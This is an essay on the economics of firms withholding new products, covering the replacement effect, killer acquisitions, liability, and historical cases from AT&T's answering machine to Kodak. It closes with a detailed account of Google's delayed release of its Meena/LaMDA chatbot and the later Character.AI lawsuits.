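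Buying talent and withholding products can therefore be parts of one strategy. The firm could spend the 45 on the whole company, or on a licence fee and salaries that draw away the few people able to finish the product. Akcigit and Goldschlag describe the same strategy with one employee, an inventor whom a monopolist hires at a high wage in order to shelve an idea. Federico, Scott Morton and Shapiro add that a dominant firm also reduces the pressure on itself to innovate when it shuts out disruptive rivals.

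But this works only for certain products. *Acquisitions for Sleep* (Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson, 2020) models an entrepreneur with a cost-saving invention who can either enter a market or sell to one of several established firms. In the model, the established firms buy and shelve only the smallest improvements. As the invention improves, the entrepreneur's profit from entering rises faster than the damage to any one established firm, so an entrepreneur with a somewhat better invention earns more by entering than any of them would pay to prevent it. If the invention is better still, an established firm buys it and uses it.

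If the same holds for AI, a dominant firm is more likely to buy and shelve a slightly cheaper chatbot than a much more powerful model. Norbäck and colleagues also find that shelving is less common when the law protects inventions better, because the entrepreneur can then earn more by entering the market and so asks a higher price for the invention. AI companies can easily imitate each other's models, so a start-up may have to sell at a low price.

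An inventor can also thwart a monopolist's attempt to keep a new product off the market. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), in *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes*, considered a technology that a monopolist would never use but would pay to keep from others. The inventor may do better by licensing it to some newcomers first, so that the product is already on sale when negotiations with the monopolist begin. In one version of the model, an inventor who goes straight to the monopolist would sell two licences if talks failed. An inventor who had already sold one would sell three more, so the monopolist would face four competitors instead of two and would pay more to prevent that.

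Tauman and colleagues give the American coffee-pod business as an imperfect example. Keurig held the patent and sold four licences in 2001. Green Mountain Coffee Roasters finished buying Keurig in 2006, then had to buy the other four licensees in 2009 and 2010 to keep its monopoly. An AI start-up can go further than Keurig by publishing its model for anyone to download, and then no buyer can withdraw it.

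A firm that buys out one rival may also face another. If the hypothetical firm paid two rivals 30 each to stay out, it would be left with 40, the same as if one rival had launched. When there are several established firms, each may wait for another to pay. If the buyer is mostly acquiring people, the effect may be short-lived, because they can leave for a competitor, as Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI.

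### Search companies and companies that sell only AI

Google has the most to lose from cannibalization because of its search advertising. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot would earn $20 billion a year but reduce Google's advertising income by $30 billion. Google would lose $10 billion a year by launching it, while a start-up would gain the full $20 billion. Google held back general release of its LaMDA chatbot until after ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent with this reasoning but also with other explanations.

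Google's reason to wait would disappear once a rival's chatbot began to take the same searches. How soon that happens depends on how readily people switch. Shapiro calls sales *contestable* if they move to whichever firm offers customers more, and argues that a firm that will keep most of its sales anyway has little incentive to innovate. People who use Google out of habit, or because it came with their phone, would give it more time to respond.

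OpenAI and Anthropic would lose less profit by replacing their older models than it may seem. If a company's best model will be out of date in six months, replacing it today sacrifices only six months of profit. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, describes the same pattern with patents, where the leader invests more in a replacement as its patent nears its end because it has less profit left to lose. An AI company can also keep selling an older model at a lower price to customers who do not need the best one, as Greenstein and Ramey's monopolist does.

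Competition makes the old profit even less secure. OpenAI's models are about as good as Anthropic's, so if Anthropic held back a better model to protect its current one, many customers could move to OpenAI within weeks. Anthropic would therefore release the better model to avoid falling behind, and would have to release another a few months later. This is not pre-emption in Gilbert and Newbery's sense, because Anthropic's release would not stop OpenAI from releasing its own model.

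By contrast, a company that sold only AI and had no close rival would keep earning a monopoly profit from its existing model for as long as its lead lasted, because its customers would have no better alternative. The replacement effect would apply to it much as it applied to Google before ChatGPT. It might also release improvements in small steps so that customers paid for each one.

### Keeping a model for the company's own use

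The replacement effect concerns a product that the firm is content to leave unused. A company may also withhold a model because it is too useful to share. In *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Davidson and Hadshar consider merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They warn that a single project would not need to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors, so it could keep them for itself.

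A commenter under the post thought this overlooked how much money the project could make. Competition between similar models currently pushes prices down towards the cost of running them. A project far ahead of everyone else could charge much more, so it would have a stronger reason to sell. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the project could collect much of this money by selling a weaker model at a large mark-up, while keeping its best model to itself and using it to extend its lead. The commenter largely accepted this, but added that keeping the best model would still have to be worth more than the income from selling it.

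A company can both use a model internally and sell it, unless something makes the two conflict. They can conflict when computing power is scarce, because chips used to answer customers' questions are unavailable for the company's own research. If the model can do the work of an AI researcher, that research may be worth more than what customers pay. Selling a model can also let competitors copy it by training on its answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with its models, and OpenAI hides much of its models' step-by-step reasoning from customers to make such copying harder.

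A simpler reason to keep a model secret is to profit from trading. A developer whose model could spot underpriced shares would earn the most while nobody else had it. If the developer sold access, customers would buy the same shares and push up the price, and much of the developer's own trading profit would disappear.

A company with a large lead loses less revenue by keeping its best model to itself, because its weaker model will still sell if nobody offers a better one. But the lead also raises the price it could charge for the best model. Whether the company should keep or sell that model probably depends on how much the model speeds up its research. If the next model would arrive only a few days sooner, the company should sell. If each later model would arrive much sooner, the company could extend its lead by keeping the model, and sell later from a stronger position. A company with a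 close rival has less choice, since it may need the revenue to pay for its next model.

The commenter also asked whether several equal developers might all decline to sell. Suppose setting up a service costs $10 million. A single seller would make $100 million, but several would compete the price down to cost and each lose the $10 million. If each developer expects the others to follow it into the market, they may all stay out. The commenter thought this unlikely, because a basic service may be cheap to set up and the first seller tends to keep its customers, as ChatGPT did after Anthropic's Claude had become as good or better. Davidson and Hadshar were also sceptical, since any developer could start selling and all of them would eventually need revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling access in 2026, which supports this view.

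### Reputation and liability

A dominant firm may also withhold a product because it has more to lose than a start-up if something goes wrong. If Google's chatbot gave people false medical advice, they might trust Google's search results less, and advertisers might leave. A start-up with the same chatbot would risk only the chatbot's sales.

However, the threat a product poses to a firm's reputation is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. A chatbot that insults its users makes the news at once, but few customers would notice that a model could help someone attack a power grid. A firm worried mainly about its reputation could release the dangerous model while delaying the rude chatbot.

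Legal liability depends more directly on the harm done, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a product would earn $100 million and has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage for which its maker would be liable. A company worth $500 billion faces an expected cost of $500 million and should withhold the product. A start-up worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $10 million, and it gains by launching.

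Here a large firm withholds the product because it is dangerous, whereas the replacement effect would lead it to withhold a harmless one just as readily. But liability deters a firm only if victims can show who caused the harm. It also deters less for the largest disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. If the product had the same 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the $500 billion company's expected loss would be only $5 billion.

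## Withheld products in other technology industries

Historians and economists have studied several firms that could have sold a new product but hesitated. The American telephone company AT&T is the most instructive example, because its monopoly profits paid for first-rate research and it had strong reasons to keep some of the results off the market.

### AT&T and the answering machine

The Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, ran nearly the whole American telephone network for most of the twentieth century. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 the Bell System controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls and 85% of those for local calls. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment.

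Some of the money went to Bell Labs, which AT&T founded in 1925. Its scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell, and one of them founded information theory. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people, of whom a third were scientists and engineers and four later won Nobel Prizes in physics. AT&T had no obligation to pay for this work. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, compares this to a tax, because telephone users paid monopoly prices and part of the money went into basic science. Bell Labs is strong evidence that a dominant company can use its profits for the public good.

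In 1934 a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, had a working answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. For six months that year, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T used the machine in its own offices but did not offer one to customers for another 17 years. Soon after Hickman demonstrated the invention, managers ordered Bell Labs to stop researching magnetic recording.

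The historian Mark Clark found the reasons decades later in AT&T's archives. Executives believed that if callers knew a conversation could be recorded, it would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". They thought businessmen might worry that a recording would be used to undo a written contract, and other people would stop discussing anything obscene or dishonest. A rival manufacturer claimed that AT&T expected to lose up to a third of its business. Wu's column for Communications of the ACM, *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, mentions a higher estimate, that callers would not want about two-thirds of calls on tape.

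AT&T feared that tape recorders would make telephones less attractive. This differs from the usual kind of cannibalization, in which customers buy the new product instead of the old one. AT&T was wrong, because people kept using telephones after answering machines became common. Secret recording does invade people's privacy, but executives raised that point because they expected worried callers to make fewer calls. Anyone who heard only the privacy argument would have thought the decision was responsible.

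Wu exaggerates when he writes that AT&T concealed Hickman's research for more than sixty years. *The Rusty Ribbon* (Morton, 1993), a history of an American tape manufacturer, lists articles that Hickman published about the work in Bell's own journals in 1933 and 1937. Competitors could have read about the technology, but they could not easily have sold an answering machine because AT&T decided what customers could attach to its lines. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* reports that AT&T banned other companies' machines for some years, with the federal regulator's support. From 1936, AT&T offered a substitute that forwarded a customer's calls to human operators. This cost customers more but did not let anyone record a conversation.

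AT&T's opposition explains only part of the delay. A Danish inventor, Valdemar Poulsen, built a magnetic wire recorder in 1898, but the American company that made it sold no more than about 170. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of that failure, attributes much of it to poor management and the inventors' preoccupation with telephones. AT&T also could not hold back magnetic recording in countries where it had no network. German firms developed a better tape in the 1930s, American investigators studied it in Germany in 1945, and several companies were selling tape in the United States within a few years. The answering machine took longer, and *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* dates the first magnetic one on the American market to 1953.

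Wu also lists many other technologies that AT&T suppressed or was slow to sell, including mobile telephones, fibre optics and fax machines. Some of these cases may have been failures of judgement. In the 1960s the engineer Paul Baran spent years trying to interest AT&T in packet switching, a method of sending data in small blocks, which the internet later used. Baran recalled that AT&T's engineers thought the idea was absurd. A firm that rejects an idea because it does not believe in it is not withholding a product, but its customers still go without. AT&T's dominance matters here too, because customers had no other telephone company to try.

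### Opening Bell's patents and breaking up the company

Bell also owned many patents it did not use. In 1934 federal investigators found that it held or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225. This is weak evidence of suppression, because Bell Labs worked in many fields where AT&T sold nothing and because unused patents are common. Norbäck and colleagues cite a survey of inventors in Europe, the United States and Japan in which a substantial share of patents were neither in use nor for sale.

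A better test came in 1956, when AT&T settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of other industries. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States. If AT&T's ownership had been holding other inventors back, they should have started building on its patents more often after the settlement. Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's, and compared this with citations to similar patents that AT&T did not own.

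Citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total, over the first five years. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, old companies by only about 6%, probably because large companies had always found it easier to negotiate a licence. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase in innovation as lasting. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the lawsuit had allowed independent semiconductor companies to get started.

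But none of the increase was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors who could now use Bell's inventions for free still had nobody to sell telephone equipment to.

That changed in 1984, when another antitrust case separated the local telephone companies from the rest of the Bell System. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies Bell had worked on with patents in similar technologies it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Their patents also covered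 a wider range of technical approaches.

After the break-up, which many people had feared would ruin Bell Labs, Bell's own patenting fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24%, but the number of its most important inventions did not fall. Other companies' gains were about ten times as large as Bell's loss. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of 15% in oil technologies after the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

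Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company can patent an invention and never sell it. But research spending in telecommunications also rose, so companies were probably not just filing more patents. The two studies together suggest that a monopolist can run an excellent laboratory and still slow down its whole field. Watzinger and Schnitzer consider this slowdown a harm of monopoly. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe could use the same figures to argue against breaking up a dominant developer.

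### Disk drives

AT&T was an unusual company, and its archives cannot show how often other firms behave the same way. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured established firms' reluctance to innovate across a whole industry, the makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. During those years, desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch drives to 3.5-inch ones. Only about half of the established manufacturers ever made the smaller drives, and they started about two years later than newcomers. The rest gradually disappeared.

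The business scholar Clayton Christensen had made this industry a famous example of successful firms that fail to adapt. A common explanation was that large, old organizations are bad at doing new things. Igami asked how much of the delay came instead from a sensible wish to protect existing sales.

An earlier draft, Igami (2013), explains the method in detail. Igami took the prices and sales of drives, and a yearly record of every manufacturer, from trade reports. Igami used the sales figures to estimate how readily customers switched between old and new drives, and then what a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, Igami inferred the cost of introducing the new drive by finding the costs that best explained when firms launched, waited or left the industry. If a firm waited when the expected profit was high, the cost must have been high too.

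With these estimates, it is possible to simulate the industry with one motive removed. The draft measures the gap as the difference between the shares of newcomers and established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the early years. The model put it at 10.3 percentage points, and Igami changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
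| Established firms ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore the chance to pre-empt rivals | 16.5 |
| Newcomers and established firms face equal costs | 51.7 |

To remove cannibalization, Igami simulated splitting each established firm into two independent businesses, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. This closed about half the gap. The study's published version, which revised the estimates, attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalization.

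The established firms were slow to launch the new drive, but not because innovation was harder for them. Their estimated launch cost was less than half that of newcomers, although the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the business. The estimates depend on how well the model describes managers' thinking, and the draft gives no margins of error for the costs.

These firms were also far from dominant. The industry had 178 manufacturers over 23 years, and the established ones were already moving faster to pre-empt rivals. A firm without rivals would lack that motive, so it would probably have waited longer. Competition also protected customers from the delay, because they could buy 3.5-inch drives from newcomers, and the firms that held back lost customers as a result.

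### Medicines

A drug company can sometimes avoid competition by buying a newcomer and shelving its product, which economists call a *killer acquisition*. The American firm Questcor, which sold the hormone drug Acthar, bought the US rights to Synacthen, a similar medicine that could have undercut Acthar. Acthar's price reached $39,000 a vial, a rise of 97,000% in 19 years, according to Equitable Growth's *Killer acquisitions lead to decreased innovation and competition*.

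Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, used the histories of more than 35,000 drug projects over 21 years to study what happened to projects after another company bought them. Buyers were less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with a drug they already had. The difference was larger when the buyer had few competitors or many years left on its own patent, because it then had more profit to protect.

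Researchers can estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions by comparing how often buyers continue overlapping and unrelated projects. Suppose buyers continue 20% of unrelated projects but only 15% of overlapping ones. If buyers who want to kill a project always do so, and all the others continue at the ordinary rate, then a quarter of the overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that killer acquisitions made up 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions in their data. They also found that these deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must report a purchase to the competition authorities. Buyers who expected no objection would have had little reason to stay under that limit.

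European evidence is less conclusive. In November 2024, the European Commission published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Lear. Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma* explains that the study began with 6,315 pharmaceutical deals between 2014 and 2018, of which 3,193 had enough public information to assess. In 240 of them, the two companies had closely overlapping projects. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that at least one project ended after 183 of those deals, and Lear found no technical or safety reason in public sources for 89 of the 183.

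Those 89 deals are about 3% of the ones Lear could assess. Some may have had good reasons that the companies never published, and others may have been killer acquisitions. The law firm Freshfields says in *The Dark Side of the Moon* that the study offers no conclusive evidence. Drug companies abandon most projects anyway, often because the medicine does not work or has dangerous side effects. An outsider who sees only that a project has ended cannot tell why, even in an industry where companies must report a great deal to regulators.

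### Intel and AMD

Economists have also found a case in which a monopolist would probably have innovated faster. Intel and its smaller rival AMD made nearly all the processors in personal computers in the 1990s and early 2000s. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon built a model of the industry in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011) and simulated it without AMD. In the simulation, the quality of processors improved 4.2% faster, but customers were about $12 billion a year worse off because Intel charged them more.

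Summarizing an earlier draft, Xiaohua Wu (2011) explains in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* that a monopolist could keep more of the value of each improvement. Durability also matters, because a computer lasts for years and Intel earns nothing more from a chip after selling it. Once most people own a computer, a monopolist competes mainly with its own old chips and can make new sales only by offering something clearly better. The replacement effect is weak in such a market because the old product no longer brings in profit.

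AI companies charge by subscription or by the token, so they keep earning revenue from an old model as long as people use it. The 4.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a dominant AI developer would do.

### The inverted U

The results for disk drives and processors could both be right if a moderate amount of competition is best for innovation, which is how Goldstein and Salib describe Philippe Aghion's work. Aghion and colleagues tested this idea in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), using data on British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition in each industry by how small profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell.

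Their explanation depends on how close the firms in an industry are to each other. Fierce competition encourages two level firms to innovate, because each earns little and would gain a great deal by pulling ahead. It discourages a firm that is already behind, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. Very competitive industries therefore tend to end up with one leader and a follower that has given up. In industries with little competition, followers do catch up, but then the firms are comfortable and neither tries hard to get ahead. As a result, innovation is fastest when competition is moderate.

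Later studies have not found the same curve consistently. Juan Correa reanalysed the British data in 2012 and found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s, when the United States set up a new court for patent appeals. Before then, more competition was associated with more innovation, but afterwards there was no clear relationship. Aamir Hashmi repeated the study with American companies in 2013 and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. However, Xiaohua Wu cites a study of supercomputers in which innovation rose and then fell as the number of competitors grew.

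The explanation for the curve is more useful for AI than the curve itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar quality, so the theory predicts that stronger competition would make them work harder to get ahead. If one of them became dominant, the effect of competition would depend on whether the others still thought catching up was worth the cost, which can't be determined from the number of companies.

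### Kodak

Kodak is the best-known example of a company that supposedly buried its own invention. In 1975, when Kodak sold about 90% of the film in the United States, its engineer Steven Sasson built the first digital camera. Sasson later told The New York Times that managers called the camera cute and told him not to talk about it.

Kodak's 1975 digital camera prototype was far from a finished product. It took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 0.01 megapixels on a cassette tape, and hardly anyone owned a computer to store the pictures on. Kodak patented the design in 1978 and kept funding research. In 1975 it had no digital camera that people would have bought, so it can't be said to have withheld one.

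By 1989, Sasson and a colleague at Kodak, Robert Hills, had built a digital camera that looked and worked much like a modern one. Sasson recalled that the marketing department could have sold it but refused, because it would take sales from film. If his memory is accurate, Kodak clearly withheld the camera to protect revenue. Only two years later, in 1991, Kodak began selling a digital camera to professional photographers for about $20,000, and it later made one of the first consumer models, which Apple sold under its own name.

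Kodak's later troubles had more to do with low profits on digital cameras than with its delay in selling them. It led the American market for digital cameras in 2005 but filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Willy Shih, who had run its consumer digital business, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that managers saw the change coming. Making film took rare chemical skills that kept competitors out, but any electronics firm could buy the parts for a digital camera. Kodak could not have earned as much from cameras as it had from film, no matter when it launched them. Its hesitation in 1989 supports the theory of cannibalization, but the company would probably have collapsed even if it had acted sooner.

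### How far these cases apply to AI

The longest delays happened where a firm could stop others from selling the same thing. AT&T controlled the telephone lines. A drug company that buys a patented medicine can block others from making it for years, and a competitor with a different drug has to run its own clinical trials. AI developers have much less protection because rivals can imitate their methods quickly and cheaply. Their customers can usually switch to another supplier, as the buyers of 3.5-inch drives could.

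A dominant developer might find other ways to keep rivals out. When Bell's patents became free to use, competitors still could not sell telephones, because Bell controlled access to customers. An AI company that also controlled the phones, office software or cloud services through which people used AI could shut out a competitor whose model was just as good. Rules that forced the company to share its research would then do little to help competitors.

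These studies measure patents, launch dates and abandoned projects, not safety. The withheld products were also mostly harmless. The answering machine and the digital camera threatened their makers' profits but posed almost no danger to people. These cases show that firms hold back products that are bad for business, but they are little evidence of whether the same firms would have held back something dangerous. Medicines are the closest comparison because a drug can kill people, but the law requires safety trials for drugs whether or not the company has competitors.

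A shelved technology also usually stops developing. AT&T had little use for magnetic tape in its own business, so once it decided not to sell answering machines, its work on steel tape languished. Kodak could not have used Sasson's camera to make better film. But AI could keep improving without being released to the public, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research.

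## Google's unreleased chatbot, 2020 to 2023

Google spent almost three years improving a chatbot that it would not release, then changed course within weeks of a rival's launch. This is the clearest case of an AI company holding back a product that threatened its main business. Employees described the decisions to reporters at the time, and Google's executives have since given their own explanations.

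### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018 and called it Meena. He wanted a program that could talk about anything, which chatbots of the time did badly. The fullest account of what followed is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal story from March 2023 carried by Fox Business. It relies heavily on unnamed current and former employees.

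Google publicly described its chatbot Meena in January 2020, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. They then had people chat with it and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, but not whether it was true. The specificity rating was there to penalize a chatbot that answers everything with "I don't know". Meena averaged 79% on the two ratings, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best of the other chatbots.

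Google published its research on Meena but did not release the chatbot. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in the announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that there would be no outside demonstration for now because of the challenges of safety and bias, but that Google might share the model with researchers in the coming months. The developers wanted Google to give at least researchers access, since OpenAI had given them a version of GPT-2 while keeping it from the public. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the chatbot, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

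### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

At Google's annual conference in May 2021, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The public still could not try it. When Shazeer and De Freitas prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left late that year and founded Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

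Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it later fired after he claimed the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine told the Journal that Google dropped the plan because his claims were causing controversy inside the company. From August, people could try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in a few structured scenarios.

### ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

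OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About a week later, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company was losing its edge to less cautious start-ups. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which summarises a CNBC report, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a faulty chatbot could damage people's trust in Google's other products, a risk that a small start-up did not face. Dean said Google wanted to put language models into more prominent products, but that it was "super important we get this right".

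Google's standards were already changing. A New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald described an internal slide presentation in which Google planned to prioritize accuracy and safety for a search engine with chatbot features. It set a lower standard for other new products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks.

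Google also scored products on their readiness for release. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing products against Google's AI principles, suggested to her staff in December that a fairness score of "80, 85 percent" might be enough. The team had been aiming for 99%. Products still needed 100% for child safety.

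Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to present a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Elizabeth Reid, a Google search executive, later testified in an antitrust trial that Google had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* disputes this, because Google had no product for the public to use at the time. According to Victor, in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, managers at Google talked of working at "Bard speed", meaning that a legal review could start and finish in a day.

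Before Google released Bard, one employee who tested it reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another reported that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In March, two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the launch. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times story carried by Communications Today, reports that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to their list. A group of senior leaders approved the launch, and Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

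### Why Google held back

The best evidence for a safety motive is the January 2020 announcement, because Google gave safety and bias as its reasons long before it had to explain why a rival had got ahead. Pichai gave a similar reason on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, saying that the version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google couldn't have released it. Google had not yet put a complete version through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce the kind they prefer.

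Pichai has an obvious interest in describing the delay as responsible. A company worried mainly about safety would also probably have given its reviewers more power. Bloomberg's sources said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google Cloud and in a few sensitive areas such as biometrics. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports the view of Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team. She said that the people warning of harm had never had much influence, and that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

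Dean and Pichai stated the concern about reputation openly, and events soon gave it some support. Google's announcement of Bard included a false claim about which telescope had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value within 48 hours of journalists pointing out the mistake. Investors may also have been reacting to Google's struggle to catch up. The dangerous advice about landing a plane had no such effect on the share price, although it could have hurt people and the telescope error could not.

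Google also had advertising revenue to protect. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's revenue, and a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. According to the Post, employees had been sending memos about adding chat to search for years, but they understood that it would reduce advertising space and might make Google liable for harmful or plagiarised answers. The concern about advertising is an example of the replacement effect. The Journal's sources also mentioned the search business, but they described executives' fear that a public demonstration would go wrong, which is partly a worry about reputation.

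Microsoft's behaviour is some evidence that search revenue mattered. Microsoft launched a search chatbot before Google did, even though it had suffered the industry's best-known chatbot embarrassment in 2016, when users provoked its bot Tay into racist remarks and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Bing had never had more than about 3% of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose there and a lot to gain. However, its partnership with OpenAI also made an early launch much easier.

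The last explanation is that the chatbot was not good enough. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Assistant and later on Bard, told Kahn that the obstacle had been that the chatbot confidently made things up. Pichai said that Google had a higher bar for quality than other companies because it ran a search engine. That is plausible, since people use a search engine to find out what is true, and Meena's high marks did not measure accuracy.

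But LaMDA's quality also depended on how much Google wanted to sell it, since a firm that expects to lose money on a new product has little reason to fix its faults. At Stanford in December 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering account than Pichai's. He said that the company had "messed up" by investing too little and not taking the technology seriously enough (Brin 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as adding that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. If Brin is right, LaMDA was unfinished partly because executives had invested too little in it.

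### Telling the motives apart

The early refusals are hard to explain by search revenue alone. Google would have lost almost no advertising revenue by letting a few researchers study Meena or by holding a small demonstration in which people talked to Pluto. Executives might have worried that a demonstration would encourage competitors, but fear of harm or embarrassment is a simpler explanation. Outside researchers could also have helped Google find the chatbot's faults, which a company concerned only with safety should have welcomed. But they would have published what they found, which gave Google a good reason to refuse if it was worried about its reputation.

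Google's internal records could further clarify why it delayed releasing LaMDA. If safety was the main reason, the records should show what scores LaMDA needed, what scores it got and how many people were working to close the gap. If revenue was the main reason, they should include forecasts of lost advertising, and perhaps a decision to keep waiting even after the chatbot had passed its reviews. A proposal to launch under another brand would suggest that Google was worried about its reputation, because a new name would protect that reputation without making the chatbot safer.

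Google's change of course after ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it seems, because any of these motives could have produced it. Waiting no longer protected search revenue once people could ask ChatGPT instead. The public had also proved forgiving of chatbots' mistakes, which reduced the risk to Google's reputation. Even an executive who cared only about safety could argue that withholding Bard would protect few people when a similar product was already available. The technology had also improved since Meena.

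The lower mark for fairness is harder to defend on safety grounds. Gennai suggested it within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, to speed up releases, but a rival's launch does not make a biased product less harmful to the people who use it. At least part of Google's standard therefore depended on Google having little to lose by waiting. The child safety requirement did not change despite the competition.

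### Character.AI

Google kept LaMDA off the market but could not stop its developers from building something similar elsewhere. In 2022 their start-up released Character.AI, which lets people create chatbots that play real or fictional characters and talk to them for as long as they like. Shazeer told the Post that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used feedback from users to improve it.

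Families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas later sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and other harm. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first case, in which a 14-year-old boy had sexualised conversations with a chatbot before he died by suicide. In another case, the family of a 17-year-old alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and described murdering parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The families' lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility because Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA.

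By then Google had made a $2.7 billion deal, in August 2024, to rehire Shazeer. The deal also brought back De Freitas and gave Google a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in October 2025, about three years after it released the product. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle the lawsuits. The filings contain no admission of liability, and Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* reports that they give no settlement amounts. A settlement would not determine whether the chatbots caused the deaths or whether Google was responsible.

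Before Bard's launch, Gennai's review team at Google had recorded that chatbots could hurt people who became emotionally attached to them, but a start-up had no duty to follow Google's reviews.

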